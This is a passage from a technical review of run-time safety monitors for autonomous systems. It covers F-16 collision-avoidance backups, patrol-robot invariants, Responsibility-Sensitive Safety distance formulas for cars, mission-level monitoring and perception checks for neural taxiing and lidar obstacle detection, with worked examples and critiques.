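The other case study simulates F-16s that fly from evenly spaced points on a circle towards its centre. The backup uses neural networks that compress a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system has covered only two aircraft at a time, and nobody has proved that the compressed version prevents collisions.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, within the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the monitor set to 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15. The monitor also interfered less when there was little danger. Four aircraft under the networks alone stayed 5,342 feet apart, while monitored aircraft flew straighter routes and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

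The final check is sound here. It requires the aircraft to be nearly level and the distance between each pair to have been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speeds, the distance between them never shrinks once it has begun to grow.

### The cost of requiring an immediate retreat

Each plan in Black-Box Simplex contains only one command from the primary controller, so the monitor rejects a command if the robot could not retreat immediately afterwards. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Model Predictive Shielding, which has the same restriction. A simulated robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept along it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could shelter in a pocket at the side, but under Model Predictive Shielding it returned there whenever the obstacle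 approached and never reached its goal.

The gatekeeper method did reach the goal. It looks for the longest time, up to 10 seconds in this test, that the robot can follow the primary controller and still retreat afterwards. The primary controller kept control in 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% under Model Predictive Shielding. Gatekeeper also keeps the last checked plan when a new one fails the check (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*). Unlike Black-Box Simplex, however, it requires a backup controller and a set of states that designers already know to be invariant under that controller.

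### A robot that has to keep coming back

A patrol robot that stops in a corner avoids collisions but no longer patrols. The rule "visit every region again and again" is hard to monitor because no finite trace can violate it. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) replaces it with a rule that a monitor can check. Each region has a number for the robot's uncertainty about what is there. This number falls while the robot observes the region, rises otherwise, and must never exceed a limit.

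In the example with two regions, the robot covers at most 0.6 units per second. A region's uncertainty grows by up to 15% per second while unobserved and shrinks by at least 20% per second while observed, and the limit is 4. A robot 2.3 units from the edge of an unobserved region needs four seconds to get there, during which the region's uncertainty can grow by a factor of 1.15⁴, or about 1.75. If the uncertainty is already above 2.29, the robot may be too late whatever it does. At 2.5, a monitor that accounts for this growth can raise the alarm immediately, while one that waits for the uncertainty to pass the limit would react four seconds later.

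Nenchev and Sotiriadis calculate the acceptable states before the mission. They start with all states within the limits, remove those from which the next step could leave the set, and repeat until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form an invariant set. During the mission, the monitor only tests whether the measured state belongs to this set, so it doesn't require information about how the navigation software chooses a route. It raises alarms but has no fallback.

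### Small invariants checked together

The full system's state consists of the robot's position, its velocity command and the uncertainty of every region. Each additional region adds a dimension, so calculating an invariant for the full system soon becomes impractical. For the two-region example, the calculation took 55 minutes and produced a set with 9,280 corner points. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore calculate a separate invariant for each region, using only the robot's position, its command and that region's uncertainty. The two smaller invariants took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds to calculate and have 72 and 108 corner points. Their "compositional monitor" reports "healthy" only if the state belongs to every small invariant.

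They claim that this monitor always agrees with one based on the full-system invariant. They call it sound, meaning it raises no false alarms, and complete, meaning it misses no violations. Both properties hold only relative to that invariant, which leaves out much of what could go wrong on a real patrol. The model has no moving obstacles, battery or internal software faults. A robot about to hit a person can therefore count as healthy as long as its uncertainties are low.

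The claim assumes that a region's uncertainty depends only on its own previous value and on whether the robot is observing it. This excludes events that affect several regions at once, such as wind spreading smoke during a fire patrol. Designers can combine such regions into one larger invariant, but the larger invariant takes longer to calculate. Each small model must also use the same map, velocity limits and growth bounds as the full model.

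Even with these assumptions, the claim depends on an unusual definition. Nenchev and Sotiriadis require the next state to stay in the invariant for *all* permitted velocities. No useful set can meet this condition as written, because a robot that can choose any velocity at every step might never visit a region. The sets they calculated are not empty, which suggests that the calculation used a narrower condition.

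The usual definition for a controlled machine requires only that at least one permitted velocity keep the state in the set. The equivalence then fails, because the robot can't be in both regions at once. Suppose it is midway between them, 0.8 units from each, and both uncertainties are 3. It can reach either region in two seconds, when the uncertainty there will be at most 3.97, so both small checks pass. But whichever region it visits, the other region's uncertainty can exceed 4 one second later. The compositional monitor therefore accepts a state that the full invariant excludes. Under this definition, the monitor still raises no false alarms relative to the full invariant, but it can miss a failure that has already become unavoidable.

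Fallbacks can conflict too, as with the aircraft that had separate monitors for the ground and a geofence. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020), which presents a framework for run-time assurance on robots, describes a delivery robot whose programmers ranked its three monitors by hand, with collisions first, the geofence second and the battery last. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) instead proposes contracts that specify each component's assumptions about the others and its guarantees in return.

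### The labyrinth experiment

Nenchev and Sotiriadis tested the compositional monitor on a 5 kg wheeled robot in an indoor labyrinth, which they divided into ten regions. Calculating each small invariant took 111 to 154 seconds. The robot found its position with a laser scanner and other sensors. During the run, the researchers placed small objects in the labyrinth. The more new objects the robot detected in a region, the more slowly that region's calculated uncertainty fell.

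The test used a patrol that failed by lingering in one part of the labyrinth and neglecting two regions. The monitor identified both and raised the alarm before the uncertainty about either one reached its limit. It raised no false alarms, and checking all ten regions took 0.3 milliseconds per step. Three trials with different starting conditions and object positions gave similar results.

The experiment shows that the monitor can run on a small robot and give early warning of this kind of failure. Nenchev and Sotiriadis do not report the warning time in seconds, so it is unclear whether an operator could have intervened in time. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the patrol was failing anyway, and a long, successful patrol would be a better test. They also could not compare the monitor with the full-system invariant, which was too large to calculate for ten regions.

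### What the monitor has to know about the machine

Neither method needs a model of the control software, but both need an accurate model of the robot's motion. In the wall example, suppose the brakes deliver only 90% of the modelled force after cycle 1. The stored plan then leaves the robot at 8.3 m with a speed of 0.3 m/s. The plan's last command is "no change in speed", so the robot creeps forward and hits the wall about six seconds later. A new plan based on the measured speed would prevent this, but the robot relies on the stored plan when no new plan passes. Designers could end the plan with "hold the brakes", or use a ModelPlex monitor to detect the weak brakes. A verified backup's guarantees may also rest on simplified equations of motion, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. Designers have to build the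 limits of those equations into the monitor, so that the backup takes over before the robot reaches a state where the guarantees fail.

Measurement errors have a similar effect, which grows over the course of the plan. Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the check for seven robots whose positions and velocities were each uncertain by up to 0.1. At the end of a 12-step plan lasting 3.6 seconds, a robot could be 0.46 units from its predicted position, and two robots could be 0.92 closer together than predicted. That is more than half the required distance of 1.7, so the monitor has to reject many plans that would have been safe. For the patrol robot, an incorrect position could prevent the monitor from detecting a neglected region.

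A monitor that does not depend on the controller's code may still depend on the controller's sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat the planner's error if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream or map.

The monitor also needs enough computing time. Calculating all the positions that seven robots could reach took about 1.5 milliseconds, but the aircraft are harder to simulate. A laptop simulates one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it can therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft, one after another. A longer plan would need faster code or several processors. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because they continue with the stored plan, but Sheikhi and colleagues consider the architecture unsuitable for systems in which checks are often late.

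Finally, the machine must start in a state from which it can stay safe. The simulated robots start at rest and can stay there, and the aircraft can begin by circling. If the robot in the wall example starts at 5 m with a speed of 3 m/s, it reaches the wall in two seconds even under full braking, so no plan can pass the check. The same problem can arise during a mission. If a person steps into the robot's path and the model did not allow for this, the stored plan may no longer be safe, and the robot needs a new safe plan.

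## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a distance rule for automated cars

A car in the middle lane of a motorway can have others on all sides, and it cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore reject any guarantee that an automated car will never be in an accident. Keeping it out of such situations, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They propose instead that the car should never *cause* an accident, and their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas that defines what causing one means. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

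The three researchers wanted a proof because road tests would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers aim for one per billion. At 30 miles per hour, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would restart the count.

RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, as five rules. A car must not hit someone from behind. It must not cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, not something it takes. It must be careful where it cannot see far. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

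### The distance between two cars

The rule against hitting someone from behind implies a minimum following distance. Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the designers assume it can achieve. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, has a response time ρ. In the worst case, it accelerates at a rate a throughout that time and then brakes only at b_min, the rate its designers can guarantee.

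- During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ².
- Its speed is now v_r + aρ, so it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
- The front car travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. With a stationary obstacle in front and no acceleration, it reduces to the single-car braking formula used earlier.

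Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking, while the front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 43.2 m.

If the front car can in fact brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the rear car needs a gap of 48.2 m. A gap of 43.2 m passes the check but is 5 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The margin added by the other pessimistic assumptions may still prevent the crash. For example, if the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops with 3.2 m to spare.

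The proof of the formula assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the case where the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² or more and the front car at 4 m/s² at most, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car speeds up for half a second before it starts to brake, and it closes the gap by 2.4 m before the two speeds match. A gap of 1 m would therefore pass the check and end in a collision. The paper adds a second formula for this case. Intel, which owned Mobileye, supported the work.

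### Dangerous situations and proper responses

RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance, which must leave a small gap after both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short, so it does not class two cars side by side in their own lanes as being in danger.

The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which distance became too short last. If the lengthwise distance did, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. If the sideways distance did, both cars must stop moving towards each other.

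The safety proof for following another car is by induction. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the formula ensures that a proper response will avoid a collision. The dangerous period therefore ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped, and a stopped car may not move until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous period.

In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to accelerate away from a tailgater, that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car ahead, and the software would have to calculate a response to all the cars together.

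*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits RSS into the Simplex architecture. The driving software is the primary controller, and the proper response is the backup. The system switches to the backup when the distance condition fails and switches back once the condition holds with a margin.

### Blame and collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response. By this definition, a car that follows the rules is never responsible. They also prove that a car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. Finally, they prove that no collisions occur if *all* road users follow the rules, a result they call "utopia".

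Neither theorem implies that one law-abiding car among ordinary drivers will avoid collisions, and the proposal includes cases in which it collides. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them. With the parameters used above, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs up to 68.2 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead, the car could still be moving at 12 m/s when it reaches them. The car must swerve if it safely can, but there may be no room.

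In another case, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the car following it crashes into the stationary one. To rule this out, a driver at 30 m/s whose brakes can decelerate the car at 10 m/s² would have to stay at least 45 m behind every car in case it was hiding a stationary one, and motorway drivers often keep much less. RSS lets the following driver assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance, and the following driver is not responsible for the crash if that assumption is false. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision, so the accident may have no clearly responsible party.

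Qi (2024) concludes in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety when automated cars share the road with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019), the RSS researchers' follow-up on driver assistance, also limits the mathematical guarantee to traffic in which everyone complies. The theorems provide no estimate of injury rates in mixed traffic.

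### Choosing the assumptions

The front car's braking ability is unknown to the rear car, so someone has to choose a value for b_max. A higher value covers more real cars but requires longer gaps. With an infinite value, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as already stopped, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such parameters, possibly with different values for human drivers, automated cars, wet roads and ice.

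Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also needs assumptions about pedestrians and hidden traffic. In one example, a person standing in a residential street is assumed to react in half a second and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². That person moves at most 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stay 50 cm away. Someone who keeps walking for longer would go beyond that distance. At a junction where a building blocks the view, the car may assume an upper limit on the speed of any traffic behind the building, because without one it could never pull out.

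Mobileye explains the compromise using the example of a street lined with parked cars. The safest automated car would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out from between the parked cars, but no human drives that slowly. Society accepts some "reasonable risk" so that traffic can move.

The engineering association IEEE (2022) addresses these choices in its standard IEEE 2846. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must at least consider in their safety models. IEEE excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate values for the assumptions. As with the limits in ASTM F3269, two manufacturers could comply and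 still choose different values.

The 2022 edition is still active as of December 2026. Its one amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road users. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) offered the amendment as an approved draft and planned to reissue it formally in the summer. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in limited motorway conditions. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses models of a driver to separate preventable scenarios, in which the system has to avoid the accident, from unpreventable ones, in which it only has to reduce the severity. This classifies scenarios by whether a driver could have avoided the accident rather than by who broke a rule.

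Mobileye's later safety method also requires failures to be at least as rare as those of human drivers. In 2024 Mobileye said this statistical requirement was insufficient by itself and that unreasonable risk must still be eliminated, but conceded that the boundary of unreasonable risk is difficult to define. According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the company that provides the system is to disclose where it has drawn that boundary. The 2017 proposal had left the choice of parameters to regulators.

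### Errors in the sensors

The proof assumes that measured distances and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, as probabilities. A miss is an error that makes a dangerous situation look safe. A ghost makes a safe situation look dangerous and can cause needless hard braking in front of another car. The researchers want fewer than one such error per billion hours. Small measurement errors worry them less, because a car that drives comfortably seldom comes close to the minimum distance.

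The proposed solution is to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and use the majority result. Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost. Suppose also that any two subsystems make the same type of error together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The probability per hour that the majority makes either type of error is then at most 6cp². If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, this bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings instead of the whole system on a billion hours.

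But tests of that length cannot measure c. If c were 1,000, a given pair of subsystems would produce on average only 0.01 joint misses in 100,000 hours. The developers would almost certainly see none, yet the bound would be 600 times their target. The argument for a small c is based on physics. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects. Fog may hide a car from a camera but is more likely to make a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, report an object that isn't there.

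If the car does not detect the vehicle ahead, nobody can guarantee that it won't hit that vehicle, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

### Following distance and traffic flow

The table shows how a single change affects the minimum gap in the two-car example. The last column gives the traffic that one lane could carry at 20 m/s if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

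| Change to the example | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| Front car could stop on the spot | 68.2 m | 980 |
| Response time of 0.6 s | 46.9 m | 1,390 |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m | 1,800 |

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving systems that run part of their computation outside the car. Response time matters more in this setting because any network delay would lengthen the required gap.

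The largest reduction in distance in the table comes from dropping the rear car's acceleration. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, made a similar change because they considered the original rule too conservative. They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's most recent acceleration, if positive, and added a fixed gap for cars at a standstill. Relaxing the acceleration assumption is fairly safe because a car's designers control its acceleration but not the brakes of the car ahead.

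Hassanin and colleagues took 6,146 car-following episodes from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes, and built both versions of the rule into two automatic speed controllers. With the modified version, the controllers drove faster on average and left smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. In most of the near-crashes, the modified rule also raised the average minimum time to collision (the time until impact if neither car changes speed) from 1.65 to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 s with the other. These figures support the rule as a way to keep more distance in near-crashes, but they are not collision rates, and the averages leave out a minority of the events.

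How conservative the distance rule should be also depends on its purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing automated cars, treats the rule's long distances as desirable on the road but unhelpful when searching for hard cases that a car could still survive. It therefore uses a variant that assumes cars react instantly and brake as hard as physically possible.

### Slopes, ice and unknown brakes

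The braking rates in the formula depend on the road. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², from 4 and 8 m/s² to about 3 and 7. The lower rate falls by a larger proportion, so the minimum gap grows from 43.2 to 58.8 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. Koopman and colleagues add that the two cars may have different grip even on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the one behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice.

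They calculated the minimum gap at 25 m/s for 42 combinations of braking ranges and got results from 1.4 to 727 m. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the rear car might be on ice and manage only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. Few people would accept a car that kept that far back on a summer day, but with a shorter gap the guarantee fails on ice.

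Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph" or "hill with possible ice patches". Designers would prove a safe distance for each region from the worst case in that region, and the car would switch between regions as conditions changed. The car could also respond to hazards it expected but had not detected. Near freezing, it would switch to an ice region before a bridge, and it would slow down if a ball rolled into the street, because a child might follow.

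This keeps the proofs free of probabilities and allows short gaps on good roads. The choice of region is still uncertain, so separate regions help only when the car can tell them apart. The car might have to test its brakes from time to time to find out how much grip it has. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work. Some events break the assumptions in any region, such as a boulder falling on the front car and stopping it faster than any brakes could.

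### Commands that leave no way to finish the route

A car can keep every required distance and still become unable to reach its destination. Suppose an electric delivery car has enough charge for 12 km, and its depot is 10 km away by the next exit. Its planning software outputs a command to stay in lane. The gap to the car ahead is 50 m, so the command passes the distance check. But the route by the following exit is 18 km, so the car can't reach the depot once it has passed the first exit.

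*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor for such errors. It receives a list of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and the remaining fuel budget. Before the car executes a command, the monitor simulates the car's motion and route progress several steps ahead. If any predicted step breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the mission impossible to complete, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in lane. The driving-safety limits concern distance, time to collision and the edge of the road. They are simpler than RSS, but RSS does not account for checkpoints or fuel either.

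In a motorway simulator, Tsai and Hariri inserted faults into the planner's commands so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted its budget. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

| Monitoring | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
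| Current mission state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Prediction, driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current mission state detected many faults but saved no missions, because it often reacted too late for the mission to recover. Looking one step ahead brought the success rate to 52%, and looking four steps ahead brought it to 72%. In a smaller test with a neural network issuing the commands, the success rate also rose, from 28% to 75% in 36 runs. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

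Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the full monitor. The fallback activated in all of them, and only nine involved late or missing detection. Twenty-four had a driving-safety failure, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car mostly lacked a good enough way to recover, since slowing down in its lane does not bring it back to a missed checkpoint. They suggest adding a planner that can find a new route.

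## Monitoring neural networks that perceive: runway taxiing and obstacle detection

The distance rules for cars assume the measured gap is correct. Many machines use a neural network to get such measurements from camera images, and nobody can bound the network's error the way the aircraft proofs bound the error of a speed sensor.

TaxiNet, a small and well-studied example, is an experimental Boeing network that guides an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes the set-up. The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5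 m of the centreline.

### In range, steady and wrong

A monitor can easily check that the estimated distance from the centreline is less than the width of the runway and doesn't jump from one image to the next. Neither check compares the estimate with the true position. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 4 m further left than it is. As the aircraft drifts from 3.4 to 3.6 to 3.8 m right of the centreline, the outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 m left, which pass both checks because they are small and change smoothly. They also pass a model monitor, which checks whether the change between successive readings fits the steering commands, because a constant error cancels out of that change. The controller settles where the output is zero, which is 4 m right of the centreline.

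Such errors are common in the recorded data. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and sorted its outputs into five position bands and three heading bands. Every output was in range, but the network chose the correct position band for 62% of the images and the correct heading band for 70%. Of the 398 images taken in the outermost left band, it placed 152 on the centreline.

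The monitor has no access to the true position either, so it needs a second source to detect such errors, as with the compass heading that was in range but wrong.

### Several monitors and a selector

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design from the aircraft systems company Collins Aerospace for the same taxiing task. The design surrounds the network with four monitors that use conventional methods.

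| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to track the distance from the centreline | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Tests whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after it has slowed or stopped |

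A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Those proofs cover the choice between estimates and the choice of command, but not the accuracy of the estimates.

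Slowing down is a useful alternative to stopping because a halted aircraft blocks the runway. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 10 m/s, points 5° away from the centreline and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop and moves 2.2 m sideways while stopping. Braking from 5 m/s, it would move only 0.5 m sideways. The lower speed also allows more time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

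To provoke failures, Collins used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors kept the aircraft safe in both tests by issuing slow and halt commands based on its predicted distance from the centreline. The presentation gives no number of runs, no distances and no rate of unnecessary stops, so the tests demonstrate the monitors but do not measure their reliability.

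### A statistical envelope for the taxiing system

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, looked for the conditions under which each of two finished networks fails. Their tool picks a starting position and heading, simulates a whole taxi run of about three minutes, and records the largest distance from the centreline. It builds a statistical model from these results and uses it to choose the next run. It concentrates on starting points near the boundary between success and failure, where another result is most informative.

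The envelope is the set of starting points from which the aircraft should stay within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline. The monitor checks whether the aircraft starts inside it. The envelope's boundary is an estimate from sampled runs in a flight simulator, whereas designers of a Simplex system would prove such a boundary.

The other rules cover the outputs and the surroundings. The outputs must stay within limits and must not freeze or jump. If the aircraft is near the right edge, it must not point further right for more than ten seconds. The camera image must be bright and sharp enough, and the situation must resemble the training data. The monitor tolerates short lapses to avoid too many false alarms. He and Schumann note that the monitor's signals "cannot contain ground truth values". They add GPS to improve the checks but do not treat its readings as verified.

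One network, trained only on images from 9 a.m., performed satisfactorily in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. This rule is easy to check, but it uses the time of day as a proxy for the shadow's position, which also depends on the season and the direction of the runway.

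The monitor can also switch between two networks. One performed better overall, while the other performed better with dirt on the lens and when the aircraft was left of the centreline. If dirt appears in certain parts of the image, the monitor activates the network that tolerates it better. The monitor also switches based on position, but this rule relies on the distance that the active network outputs. A network that wrongly placed the aircraft on the side where it performs better would therefore stay in control. He and Schumann do not report how many failures the complete monitor prevented.

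### From single errors to a whole taxi run

One wrong estimate rarely takes an aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller can correct its course after the next image. To calculate how errors accumulate, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities taken from the 11,108 images and combined it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used a program to compute the probability that the aircraft would move more than 8 m from the centreline or turn more than 35° away from it.

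The calculation assumes that the images are representative, that conditions do not change, and that each error is drawn independently. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. An aircraft in the outermost left band has a 38% chance of appearing to be on the centreline. The chance of five such errors in a row is 0.8% if they are independent, but could be close to 38% if a shadow causes the error and remains in view.

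Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules for detecting activity inside the network that tends to accompany large errors. If an image fails the guard, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82% of the images. Among those, the share with the correct heading band rose from 70% to 76%, so almost a quarter were still wrong. The guard also lowered the calculated risk for the aircraft. The calculated probability of an abort was low, but this again assumes that repeated images fail independently, and a dirty lens would spoil all of them.

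In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) later separated the images by lighting. They found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They also calculated the worst-case probability of a large deviation over 40 steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and points straight ahead.

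| Lighting | Probability of a large deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Using a separate table for each lighting condition corrects for lighting, but the method still draws every error independently within each condition.

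Other analyses make different assumptions about the errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, so it does not rely on representative images. Watson and colleagues point out that such methods set requirements for the network but cannot quantify the risk when it fails to meet them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) trains its own network for a simulated taxiing task and calibrates it by conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set of possible states. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability if the images in service resemble those used for calibration.

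### Perception Simplex: a detector with known limits

Obstacle detection allows a stronger check, because a much simpler program can establish that something solid is in the way. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect the obstacle (a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion). In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying them.

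The design adds a second detector that uses lidar and an existing geometric algorithm to locate obstacles without classifying them. If it finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed and that the car could hit, the car brakes to a stop. Otherwise the learned software keeps control.

The algorithm compares neighbouring lidar points from the ground upwards and marks an obstacle where the slope between them changes by more than 10°. For example, a lidar might sit 2 m above flat ground, with two neighbouring beams that would reach the ground 20 m and 25 m away. If a box 0.4 m tall stands 21 m away, the second beam hits it at a height of 0.32 m, 1 m beyond the point where the first beam hits the ground. The slope between these two points is 18°, so the algorithm marks an obstacle.

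If the box stands 24 m away, the 25 m beam hits it 8 cm above the ground and 4 m beyond the last ground point. The slope between these two points is about 1°, so the algorithm classes the new point as ground. The 33 m beam passes over the box, so the algorithm misses it. A box taller than 0.55 m would intercept both beams, and the vertical line between the two resulting points would reveal it.

For each distance, calculations of this kind give a minimum height, and the algorithm always separates obstacles taller than this from the ground. The analysis first appeared in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). It assumes that the laser pulses return from the first solid object they meet, that the obstacle is wide enough to catch a pulse (the required width is less than 20 cm at 75 m), and that at least one pulse hits the ground in front of it. The proof doesn't cover the later steps that remove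 false detections and draw boundaries around obstacles, although the working system uses them.

Bansal and colleagues turn the detection distance into a speed limit with the same braking formula as before. In their simulation, the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², responds in 0.01 s and must detect obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, which gives a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed the car stops in about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m in clear air. If the car could brake at only 4 m/s², the limit would drop to about 13 m/s.

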